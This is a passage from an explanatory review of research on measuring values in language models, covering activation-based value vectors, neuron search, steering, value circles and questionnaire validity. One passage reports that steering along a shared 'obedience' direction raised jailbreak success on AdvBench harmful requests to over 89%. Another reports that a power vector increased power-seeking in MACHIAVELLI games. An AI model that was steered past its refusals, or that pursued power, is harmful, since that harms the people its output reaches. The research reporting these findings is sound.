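The pilot also showed how hard it is to catch labelling errors when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that staff withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because they strongly suspected that a badly worded question had made it misleading. The appendix also warns that a labelling model will find a problem in nearly every conversation unless it can answer that there is none. Both studies of Claude's values gave the labelling model a similar option, as it could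 answer "none" in the first and mark any value as absent in the second.

Outside researchers who can't see logs of real conversations can write their own prompts. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) turned 55 World Values Survey questions into requests for advice and put them to Claude Sonnet. Anyone can repeat such a test, and users' choice of topics can't distort the results, but it doesn't show how often real users ask for that kind of advice.

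## Finding values in a model's internal activations

The methods described so far measure what a model writes. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can also measure what happens inside the network while it writes. They look for a pattern in the activations that correlates with a value such as benevolence, then change the pattern and see whether the answers change. This approach assumes that a value is an internal state that shapes the output.

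These studies mostly used activations from the residual stream, a list of numbers (3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B) that each layer updates by adding its output. Researchers usually assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. The studies below all used open models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest commercial chatbots.

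### Training a classifier

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, introduced a method called ConVA, which learns a direction from example texts. For each of Schwartz's ten values, GPT-4o wrote 100 short texts that express the value and 100 that express its opposite. The researchers ran the texts through a model and recorded the activations at each layer. They then trained a linear classifier to estimate the probability that an activation **a** came from a text expressing the value:

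P(value) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **a** + *b*))

Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* until the classifier separates the two groups as well as it can. The activations with a probability of exactly 50% form a flat boundary between the groups. The weights **w** point at a right angle to this boundary, in what mathematicians call its normal direction, which is also the direction in which the probability rises fastest. Scaling **w** to a length of 1 gives the value vector:

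**v** = **w** / |**w**|

A classifier will use any difference between the two groups of texts, even one unrelated to the value. When Jin and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o to write sentences for and against security, the two groups shared only three of their 25 most frequent words. The sentences in favour often contained "digital" and "financial", so a classifier could have learned to detect those topics instead of support for security.

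They therefore gave GPT-4o each positive text and asked for a negative version that kept the scenario and sentence structure but reversed what the character did. The two groups then shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, and the words found only in the positive texts included "safe" and "peace". Three people checked 200 of the texts for all ten values and judged between 95% and 99% of them suitable.

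As a further check, the researchers listed the tokens that each vector made more likely in a late layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These included "perseverance" for the achievement vector and "indulge" for the hedonism vector. The results for the power vector were less convincing because "politician" appeared among several fragments of code and foreign words. The tokens for the security vector included "Installing" and "/security", so some of the association with computers may have remained.

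### Subtracting one average from another

A simpler method, the difference in means, needs no classifier:

**v** = average activation of texts that express the value − average activation of texts that don't

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two texts that express benevolence have activations of (4, 6) and (6, 4), which average (5, 5). Two texts that don't express it have activations of (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average (2, 1). The value vector is then (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4), and its length is 5.

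An activation's position along this vector is its dot product with (3, 4), divided by 5. The two averages are at positions 7 and 2. A new text with an activation of (4, 3) is at (12 + 12)/5 = 4.8, which is slightly closer to 7, the average for texts that express benevolence.

A classifier trained on the same four texts would find a slightly different direction. The two numbers add up to 10 in both benevolent texts and to 3 in both others, so the direction (1, 1), about 8 degrees from (3, 4), separates the groups most cleanly. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the directions found by the two methods can differ much more.

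Another variant starts with pairs of texts, one for and one against a value, and calculates the difference in activation for each pair. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) applies principal component analysis to these differences to find the main direction along which they vary. To steer a model towards two values at once, it adds their vectors.

### Searching for value neurons

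A value vector doesn't show which parts of the network produce it. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, used a method called ValueLocate to search for the individual neurons involved. A neuron here is a small unit within a layer that computes one number, its activation, and adds its own fixed list of numbers, multiplied by that activation, to the residual stream.

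The search covers Schwartz's four higher-order groups instead of the ten values. GPT-4o helped write 640 descriptions of people who hold a value or its opposite, and 15,000 questions about everyday dilemmas. The model reads a description, with an instruction to immerse itself in that outlook, and then answers a question. For each neuron, the researchers compare how often it is active under the two kinds of description:

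difference = share of prompts with positive activation (value) − share of prompts with positive activation (opposite)

The researchers count a neuron as supporting a value if the share of prompts in which it is active is at least 3 percentage points higher for prompts that favor the value than for prompts against it. They count it as opposing the value if the difference is −3 points or lower. For example, a neuron active in 62% of the prompts for conservation and 55% of the prompts against it has a difference of 7 points, so it counts as supporting conservation. Lowering the threshold let the researchers change the model's answers more, but made the text worse.

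In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4% of the 14,336 neurons in each layer (at most about 57) passed the threshold. Most of those that passed were in the middle layers. Comparing opposite descriptions helps exclude neurons that respond to any question about personal priorities.

### Steering as a causal test

Even a perfect classifier doesn't show that the network uses the information the classifier detects. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a nonlinear classifier could detect all five families of factual concepts in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but the concepts did not align with the directions that the model's output stage uses. According to the paper, steering the model by adding a difference-in-means vector fails in such cases.

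To test for a causal effect, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the value vector to its activations while it writes:

new activation = **a** + *α***v**

In the two-dimensional example, adding (3, 4) once moves (2, 1) to (5, 5), the average of the benevolent texts. A larger *α* has a stronger effect, but too large a value makes the text ungrammatical or harms the model's other abilities.

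ConVA calculates the smallest change that will satisfy its classifier. If the required probability is *P*₀, then:

*α* = [ln(*P*₀ / (1 − *P*₀)) − (**w** · **a** + *b*)] / |**w**|

For example, if the required probability is 90%, **w** has length 2, and **w** · **a** + *b* is −1 (a probability of 27%), then *α* is (2.2 + 1)/2 = 1.6. Steering does not change an activation that already meets the requirement. A separate program, the gate, switches steering off when a question is unrelated to the value.

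Jin and colleagues tested ConVA on Llama-2-7b-chat with 100 questions for each value, such as whether to choose a stable degree course or a riskier one. Three human raters judged that the steered model's answers prioritized the target value in 79% to 87% of cases, compared with 47% to 52% for a difference-in-means vector and 30% to 43% for a prompt instructing the model to hold the value. ConVA also worked when the prompt instructed the model to violate the value, and it had the highest success rate for most values on eight other models.

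The average score on four knowledge tests unrelated to values fell from 47.6% to 45.5% with the gate and to 27.2% without it, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Su and colleagues steered models by amplifying neurons that supported a value and preventing neurons that opposed it from having positive activations. Their usual setting raised a neuron's activation by 14% if its difference was 7 points. A judge model then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they reflected the value. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores for the four groups of values ranged from 4.08 to 4.68. The best scores from three other methods of finding neurons, none of them designed for values, ranged from 3.85 to 4.42.

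Editing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made little difference, so the effect did not come from disturbing the network in general. ValueLocate also did best on the three other models tested (Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-9B), except on self-enhancement in Gemma.

Random neurons are a fairly easy control, however. A harder test is whether steering towards one value leaves the others alone. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, applied this test to ConVA, without its gate, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured what they call value leakage:

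leakage ratio = rise in a value when steering towards another value / rise in the same value when steering towards it

A ratio of 0.5 for power and achievement would mean that steering towards achievement raised power half as much as steering towards power did. ConVA's average ratio was 0.673. The researchers' own method, which edits the neurons most closely aligned with the value vector, had a ratio of 0.402.

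Some leakage is consistent with Schwartz's theory, because someone who values achievement more will probably value power more. But ConVA's leakage spread widely across the four higher-order groups, while leakage from neuron editing mostly stayed within the target value's group. The gap between the two averages may also be somewhat inflated, because ConVA barely raised some values, including power, even when targeting them, and dividing by a small rise produces a large ratio.

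### Values that a prompt requests and values that it doesn't

ConVA derives its vectors from texts that GPT-4o wrote, and ValueLocate identifies its neurons from answers a model gives while playing a role. Neither method necessarily shows how a model expresses a value when nobody has asked it to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) directly compared how models express values when prompted to and when not, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

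The researchers started with 26,334 opening messages that real users had sent to chatbots and that were relevant to Schwartz's values. The models answered them without special instructions, and again with one of 500 prompts that told them to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers in each condition into those that expressed the value and those that didn't. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in each answer and subtracted one group's average from the other's. For each value, this gave an "intrinsic" vector from the unprompted answers and a "prompted" vector from the prompted ones.

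The intrinsic and prompted vectors for a value generally pointed in partly similar directions. To test whether each had its own effect, the researchers removed from each vector the part that pointed along the other. For example, if the intrinsic vector is (3, 4) and the prompted vector is (5, 0), the part of the intrinsic vector along the prompted one is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 4), which is at a right angle to the prompted vector.

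The table shows how much steering with each vector raised the target value in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over the ten values and five languages.

| Vector | PVQ ratings (1 to 6) | Free-text answers to PVQ items (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, with the prompted part removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, with the intrinsic part removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

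All the vectors came from English conversations but also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they capture more than a set of English words.

Han and colleagues conclude that prompted vectors contain additional information that makes them better at steering. They clearly steer PVQ ratings better, but the advantage nearly disappears in free-text answers. Some of the additional information may therefore concern how to fill in a questionnaire as instructed. The researchers also used the PVQ to choose the layer and strength of steering, so the gains on it may be somewhat overstated. In a separate set of dilemmas, both kinds of vector again made the models favour the target value more.

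The part shared by the intrinsic and prompted vectors seems to encode most of a value's meaning. The researchers calculated one shared direction for each of the ten values and reduced these directions to a two-dimensional map. The map retained 72.5% of the variation and grouped the values roughly as Schwartz's theory does. A map made from the differences between the intrinsic and prompted vectors did not arrange the values in a circle. Neurons aligned with the shared direction for security responded to text about institutional risk and safety.

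Each vector has a remainder, which is the part it doesn't share with the other. Steering with the intrinsic remainder produced more varied language than steering with the prompted one (about 40% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 20%). The complete vectors differed much less (36% and 34%). For the value of achievement, frequent words included "provide" and "consider" with the intrinsic remainder, and "achieve" and "excellence" with the prompted one.

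The prompted vectors also shared a component unrelated to any particular value. When the researchers subtracted each intrinsic vector from its prompted counterpart, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The researchers suspected that this shared direction represented obedience to the prompt.

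To test this, they gave the models harmful requests along with prompts that encouraged compliance, and steered the models along the common direction. On the AdvBench requests, the attack success rate rose from 13.3% to 97.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 27.0% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Steering also helped the models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation, but not strict formatting rules that they already followed poorly.

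The way the researchers sorted the answers may explain this result. When a model is prompted to prioritise tradition, an answer that doesn't express tradition also fails to follow the prompt. The difference between the two averages therefore reflects both tradition and instruction-following. ValueLocate probably has less of this problem, because the model is following instructions under both of the descriptions the method compares.

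### Whether value vectors form a circle

If value vectors capture what values mean, their directions should reflect how the values relate to one another. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory, plus objectivity.

 

They built a dataset of 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that reflects a value and an answer that is neutral about it. Most examples come from people's arguments about religion, politics and other subjects. Crowdworkers had labelled these arguments with values, and a language model wrote the neutral answers to go with them. In a manual check of 100 examples, 89 of the generated answers were judged valid.

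The researchers placed the 20 values at equal distances around a circle, so neighbours are 360/20 = 18 degrees apart. The theory then predicts a similarity for every pair:

predicted similarity = cos(18° × number of steps between the values, by the shorter route)

Caring for people close to oneself is one step from concern for all people, so their predicted similarity is cos 18°, or 0.95. Caring for close others is five steps from tradition (cos 90° = 0) and ten steps from dominance over others (cos 180° = −1). The full 20 × 20 matrix covers 190 different pairs.

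To get the corresponding figures for a model, the researchers extracted 20 value vectors and subtracted their average from each, which removes what they all share. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. A rank correlation between the two matrices shows whether the pairs that should be most similar are the most similar.

They compared seven ways of obtaining the vectors. Four, like the difference in means, are based on where the activations for the two kinds of answer lie. The other three optimise the vector to make the model prefer the value-aligned answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The last column shows the increase in how often the base model picked the value-aligned answer out of two when steered.

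| Method | Basis of the vector | Rank correlation, base model | Rank correlation, instruction-tuned model | Gain in accuracy, base model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activations, split into separate features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| CAA (difference in means) | Activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
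| BiPO | Behaviour | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | Behaviour | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | Behaviour | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
| No steering (raw activations) | Activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | n/a |

OPT steered the base model about as well as SAS did, but its vectors barely reflected the circle. None of the correlations for the behaviour-optimised methods was statistically significant. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that these methods find shortcuts that change the answer without using the model's representation of the value.

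On Llama-3.1-8B, the circle again appeared only with the activation-based methods, but the methods differed more in steering performance. Three of the activation-based methods gained 17.6 to 19.9 points, while the behaviour-optimised methods gained only 6.0 to 7.5. The fairest comparison is between ODESteer and COLD-Steer, which gained similar amounts (6.6 and 7.5 points). Their rank correlations were 0.31 and −0.04, so the main finding still holds.

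A correlation of 0.51 is moderate. The published p-value, below 10⁻¹³, was calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, but they all come from the same 20 vectors, so it overstates the strength of the evidence. We shouldn't expect a perfect match, since people's own answers only approximate the circle.

Some of the match may also come from how the crowdworkers labelled the arguments. They could assign several values to one argument, and if they often chose caring and concern for all people together, the vectors for those two values would come from similar arguments. When the researchers used as many arguments with a single label as they could, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.22 to 0.12 for the raw activations, and it stayed below 0.08 for the behaviour-optimised methods. Rewording all the questions and answers had much less effect on SAS, whose correlation was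 then 0.44.

Larger models matched the theory better within the same family. With the difference in means, the correlation rose from 0.25 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.46 for the 9-billion-parameter model. General ability did not reliably predict the match across families, since Gemma-4-31B scored 0.38 while a Qwen model about an eighth of its size scored 0.41.

The researchers also steered towards each value in turn and measured the change in the other 19, to test whether the values affected one another as the circle predicts. After adjusting for how easy each value was to steer, they found that the activation-based methods tended to raise neighbouring values and lower opposite ones. With the behaviour-optimised methods, this pattern was weak in Qwen and reversed in Llama.

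Across the 14 combinations of method and model, vectors that matched the circle better also had effects that followed it more closely (a correlation of 0.84). But the gain in accuracy on the target value predicted these effects almost as well (0.78), so the vectors' match to the circle may matter only slightly more than their strength.

### Why successful steering does not identify a value

The behaviour-optimised vectors show that a direction can produce the right answers without fitting the theory of what the value is. There is also a mathematical reason to expect many such directions. If a model's output depends only on the first of two numbers in its activations, adding (1, 5) has exactly the same effect as adding (1, −5), although the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions.

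*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves a general version of this for small changes. If the output doesn't respond to some direction, researchers can add any amount of that direction to a steering vector without changing what the model writes. Observing the output therefore can't show which of the resulting vectors the model uses.

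They tested the idea on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random direction at a right angle to the steering vector changed the measured trait by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider negligible. The test is less demanding if the steering vector is much longer than the random one, because their sum then points in almost the same direction as the steering vector alone.

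They also extracted each vector with two methods. The cosine similarity between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the output differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Two weak vectors would also have similar effects, so this result is convincing only where each vector clearly changed the output.

Steering is still a useful test, because a direction that has no effect at any reasonable strength probably doesn't represent a value that shapes the output. If steering does have an effect, researchers still need other evidence that the direction represents a value. For example, they can check whether the effect also appears in new languages and tasks, or whether steering changes related values in predictable ways.

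### Representing a value and being guided by it

A model has to represent the concept of power to summarise *Macbeth*, but this doesn't mean it favours power when it gives advice. Jin and colleagues obtained a vector for each of Schwartz's ten values, so obtaining a vector can't show which values a model puts first.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct without steering put achievement first in only 6% of the questions. ConVA raised this to 28%, and neuron editing raised it to 52% at a setting that kept the text fluent. The network therefore contained something related to achievement that rarely decided its answers. The 6% figure may be low partly because some answers listed pros and cons without choosing.

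The arrangement of the vectors is also mainly evidence about concepts. Jin and colleagues found that related values had similar vectors in Llama-2-7b-chat, but so did some opposing values, such as security and self-direction. They suggest that the model has some understanding of how values relate but may not hold consistent values itself. The circle in *Steering Geometry* fits this interpretation because it was clearer in the base model, which had not been trained to advise users, than in the instruction-tuned model.

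Su and colleagues criticise tests based on judgements for measuring a model's understanding of values more than its own tendencies. Their own search is open to a similar objection, because the prompt tells the model which outlook to adopt and the neurons may therefore help it to portray a value on request. Han and colleagues' intrinsic vectors come closer to the model's own tendencies, because no prompt told it what to prioritise. But a judge decided which answers expressed a value, and an answer can discuss tradition at length without recommending it.

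Tests of a model's actions are more informative than tests of its vocabulary. Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of choices in text-based games. The power vector increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while the benevolence vector reduced both. These vectors can therefore influence a model's choices in a game as well as how it talks about values.

Adding a vector shows only that a value can influence a choice. To find out whether it normally does, researchers have to remove the value. Su and colleagues came close to this by suppressing the neurons that supported a value, which lowered its score. But they also amplified the opposing neurons at the same time, and that may have caused the drop.

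A cleaner test would remove only the component along the value vector. In the two-dimensional example, the activation (4, 3) is at position 4.8 along the benevolence vector. Subtracting 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.12, −0.84), which is at position 0. Suppose a model normally advises an employee to drive a sick friend to hospital instead of finishing a report. If the advice changes after this subtraction, but not after subtracting random vectors of the same size, the benevolence vector probably helped guide the choice. If the advice stays the same, either benevolence did not determine it or the network also represents benevolence somewhere else.

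## Whether human value categories fit language models

Schwartz derived his value categories from the needs of people, who have bodies, live in groups and depend on one another. A chatbot has no body to protect and no family customs to follow, so these categories may not suit it. Most of the studies described so far used them anyway, and several found results that looked human-like.

"Human-like" can mean that a model ranks values as most people do, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. It can also mean that the model's values correlate with each other as people's do, so that runs with higher power scores tend to have lower benevolence scores. Or it can mean that the model's values are linked to its behaviour as people's are, so that the model also gives more to charity in runs where it scores higher on benevolence. As in the survey comparisons, a model can match people's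 average scores without matching the correlations between them.

### Value Anchoring

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, tested both how models rank values and how those values correlate. They gave six models the PVQ-RR, a questionnaire that measures 19 values with three items each. The models answered all 57 items in one session, 300 times for each of five prompts, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The researchers compared the results with data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

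The basic prompt contained only the instructions. Three others had the model answer as a person with a certain name, as a person with a certain age, gender, job and hobby, or as a character the model had invented. The fifth, called Value Anchoring, had it answer as a person with one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

The models' rankings mostly matched the human ranking, and many combinations of model and prompt had a rank correlation with it above 0.8. The main exception was GPT-4 with the basic prompt, which ranked obeying rules first and caring for close others 18th, while people ranked them 16th and first, respectively.

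To compare the correlations, the researchers drew a map for each model and prompt, placing values that correlated strongly across the 300 runs close together. They then rotated and shifted each map to fit the human one and added up the squared distances between matching values. The table shows these sums at a temperature of 0.7. A sum of 0 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Basic | Name | Demographic details | Invented character | Value Anchoring |
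|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The basic prompt never produced a human-like map. This may be partly because the answers barely varied between runs, so there was little except noise to correlate. The poor match is therefore only weak evidence that the models relate values to one another differently than humans do.

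Value Anchoring gave the closest match for most models. Invented characters did equally well for GPT-4, and demographic details did slightly better for Gemma 2 27B. For Gemma 2 9B, names alone worked almost as well as anchoring, even though they don't mention any value. But at a temperature of 0, the match for names was only half as close (0.23).

### What an anchored result shows

When Rozen and colleagues anchored a model to a value, it scored that value highest, neighbouring values high and distant values low. Averaged over the 19 anchors, the scores rose and fell in a wave around the circle of values for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

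A wave of this kind is enough to produce the value circle. Suppose the 19 values are evenly spaced, and a model scores each one by the cosine of its angle from the anchor. Across the 19 anchors, the correlation between any two values is then:

correlation = cos(angle between the two values)

Neighbouring values are about 19 degrees apart, so they correlate at 0.95. Values nine steps apart, the furthest possible, correlate at −0.99.

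The prompt names one value, and the model has to work out the ratings for the other 18. A good match therefore shows that the model has learned which values people tend to hold together. It may have learned this from ordinary writing or from published descriptions of Schwartz's theory, and the study can't show which. The match also doesn't describe the model's default answers, because the researchers created most of the differences between runs by assigning the values.

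### Assigned values and behaviour

*Teaching Values to Machines* also examines the links between values and behaviour. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera put more than five million questions to seven open models, including Llama-3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. Each prompt told the model to imagine being a person who places great importance on a particular value, such as power, and described that value in a sentence. The model then answered the PVQ-40 and five questionnaires about charity, helping, everyday behaviour and personality.

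Weighting the ten values equally would not produce a realistic population, because up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. The researchers got the best results when they represented this group with answers the model gave without a value prompt. The average similarity to the human value map was then 0.83 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.79 for equal weights.

To compare how values relate to behaviour in models and in people, the researchers correlated each value with each behaviour, once for each model and once for people, and then correlated the two sets of results. Averaged over the seven models, this second correlation was 0.78 for a charity game, 0.73 for everyday behaviour, 0.64 for personality, 0.45 for choices between charitable causes and 0.39 for helpfulness.

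These figures measure whether the pattern is right, but not whether the links are realistically strong. Suppose three values correlate with giving at 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 among people, and at 0.4, 0.8 and −0.4 in a model. The match would be a perfect 1, although the model's correlations are four times as large. The behaviour was also hypothetical, since the models only answered questions about it. And because the same value prompt preceded both questionnaires, the prompt alone could have produced the link between them.

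In a harder test, the researchers replaced the value prompt with a completed PVQ, so the model had to infer the person's values from the ratings. The average match with human value-behaviour links fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B did about equally well in both tests (0.68 and 0.66), but Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17. Some models can therefore work out how a person would behave without an explicit description of the person's values, but larger models are not necessarily better at it.

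### Deriving categories from the models

Researchers can also look for value categories in what models write, instead of testing whether models fit human categories. Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt, called ValueLex, in *Beyond Human Norms*. They asked more than 30 models to list their values, varying settings such as temperature to create 525 "respondents". The answers contained 197 distinct terms, which they grouped into three dimensions: competence, character and integrity. Unlike Schwartz's values, these dimensions did not inherently conflict. Base models produced four dimensions closer to Schwartz's, which suggests that later training changes which values a model lists. Raising the temperature only makes a model's answers more random, so the respondents were probably less varied than their number suggests.

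Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, avoid asking models about their values directly. Their method builds on GPV, which scores the values in free text, and has five steps:

1. **Extract perceptions.** A language model splits text written by other models into short statements that each express one view.
2. **Name the values.** A second model lists the values behind each statement. With the terms from ValueLex added, this gave 1,183 distinct values.
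3. **Remove duplicates.** When two values mean nearly the same thing, the program keeps the more frequent one. This left 123.
4. **Measure the values.** The researchers combined 33 models with 21 prompts to get 693 test subjects. Each subject answered 123 requests for advice, and GPV scored the answers.
5. **Find the structure.** Principal component analysis groups the values whose scores rise and fall together across the subjects.

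The result was five factors. The table gives their reliability as Cronbach's alpha.

| Factor | Typical values | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | 0.72 |

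The differences in alpha mostly reflect the number of values in each factor. If *k* values have an average correlation of *r* with one another, the standardised alpha is:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Social responsibility contains 43 values and rationality only four. By this formula, the average correlation between values is about 0.34 in social responsibility and 0.39 in rationality, so the values in rationality are slightly more closely related, despite its lower alpha. The researchers also dropped some values to make the factors clearer and more reliable.

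The five factors form a rough circle. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlate positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking. Fitting a circle to five factors is a weaker test than fitting one to Schwartz's ten values, because it involves only ten correlations instead of 45.

The design also makes the categories less independent of human ones than they appear. Twenty of the 21 prompts were adapted from Value Anchoring, and 19 of these assigned the model a value from Schwartz's refined theory. One prompt told the model to answer as an assistant that desires an exciting life, and another told it to answer as one that desires to obey all rules and laws. The contrast between risk-taking and rule-following may therefore come largely from the prompts. ValueLlama, which scored the answers, could also have contributed to the circular pattern, as in the original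 GPV study.

Ye and colleagues criticise ValueLex partly because correlations calculated with its method contradict Schwartz's circle of values. But this is a fault only if the circle applies to language models, and both studies set out to question whether it does.

The researchers tested consistency by scoring 17 models on two sets of prompts. Each model's two profiles correlated at 0.87 on average, but at only 0.19 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. More consistent models also tended to be safer (a correlation of 0.73), but this result depends on three models that were the least consistent and the least safe. Among the other 14, the published figures give a correlation of about zero.

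The new system fitted the models' scores better than Schwartz's values on the comparative fit index (0.68, against 0.56 for his four groups and 0.23 for his ten values). However, psychologists usually look for at least 0.90, and the new system did slightly worse than both versions of Schwartz's on another index, RMSEA. The comparison also favoured the new factors because the researchers had derived them from half of the same data. So far, the evidence that Schwartz's categories fit these models poorly is stronger than the evidence that the new ones fit well.

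### Whether the meanings of words explain the structure

A more basic objection is that the correlations between answers to a questionnaire may come from its wording. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) give an example in *Predicting Survey Responses*: someone who agrees that "Today is Monday" will almost certainly agree that "Tomorrow is Tuesday". The answers correlate because of what the sentences mean, so we learn nothing about the person from the correlation. Similarly, though less obviously, someone who says they like working at a company will probably also say they do not want to quit.

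Researchers compared survey questions about leadership and motivation using programs that estimate how similar two texts are in meaning. These estimates explained 60% to 86% of the variation in how strongly people's answers to different questions correlated. Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon (2024), in *Measuring the menu, not the food*, review later studies and conclude that much psychological research has measured how people represent a subject in language, rather than the subject itself. In one of the studies, a person's first four or five answers to a leadership questionnaire were enough to predict the next 40 fairly well. In Value Anchoring, a model similarly fills in the remaining answers from one stated value.

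In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) tested the objection on the PVQ-RR. They used language models to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The items all describe what matters to someone, so their embeddings start out similar. They subtracted the average embedding to remove this shared part, which allowed opposing values to have negative similarities. The similarities between the 19 values, computed without any respondents, explained 55% of the variation in the human results, and a map of them resembled the human one.

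A program that predicts text could therefore reproduce much of the value circle without having any values. The same objection applies to the circle that Han and colleagues found in activations.

But *Culture Blind Leadership Research* notes that the theory predicts how answers relate to one another, not how high the scores are. The meanings of the items therefore can't explain why a model rates benevolence above power when nobody has told it what to value. This makes the objection much stronger against the circle of values than against their ranking, although the ranking could still come from a tendency to give socially desirable answers.

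Wording also predicts some questionnaires much better than others. The programs that Arnulf and colleagues used failed on a personality test. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) applied a modern embedding model to a 50-item personality questionnaire and compared the results with answers from 874,434 people. Pairs of items with more similar meanings tended to get more similar answers, but the correlation was only 0.46. The embeddings hardly captured opposites, since items with opposite meanings on the same trait were about as similar (0.58) as items on different traits (0.57).

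The best reply to the objection is that psychologists choose items whose meanings reflect the construct. A test of benevolence, for example, needs items with related meanings, such as those about caring for friends. Yanitski and Westbury argue that agreement between wording and answers is evidence about a construct, but not proof that it exists. Liu (2026), in *What are we really measuring?*, is more critical of such scales but accepts that they can be valid. The problem arises when a scale predicts nothing beyond what its wording implies.

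A good test should therefore look for links that the wording would not suggest. Yanitski and Westbury cite a study of psychiatric symptoms in which people's answers about insomnia and physical symptoms were correlated even though the items were not similar in wording, perhaps because the symptoms have a common bodily cause. For a language model, researchers could check whether its benevolence score predicts what it does in a task with no mention of care or kindness, or whether the score stays similar when they reword the items. Such a link would be better evidence of a lasting value tendency than another circular arrangement of values.

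### When the same score means different things

A questionnaire that works well for people may measure something else in a model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

A test has measurement invariance if two respondents with the same strength of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

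P(rating | trait, group) = P(rating | trait)

Researchers usually check this by modelling each rating as:

rating = *α* + *λ* × trait + error

Here *λ*, the factor loading, measures how strongly the rating depends on the trait, and *α* is the rating when the trait strength is zero. Suppose that *α* = 1 and *λ* = 1 for people on a benevolence item, so a person with a trait strength of 4 gives a rating of 5. If *α* = 5 and *λ* = 0 for a language model, it gives a rating of 5 at any trait strength, so only the person's rating is a sign of benevolence. Comparing the average scores of people and models requires both numbers to be the same in the two groups. If only the loadings match, researchers can still compare how the trait relates to other things within each group.

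Similar averages are weak evidence of invariance. Personality tests often include reversed items, where agreement lowers the trait score. A model that answered 4 out of 5 to everything would score 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, it would average 3, which is close to the human average on many traits. The PVQ has no reversed items, so researchers can't detect this pattern by comparing the two kinds of item, although centring the scores would remove its effect.

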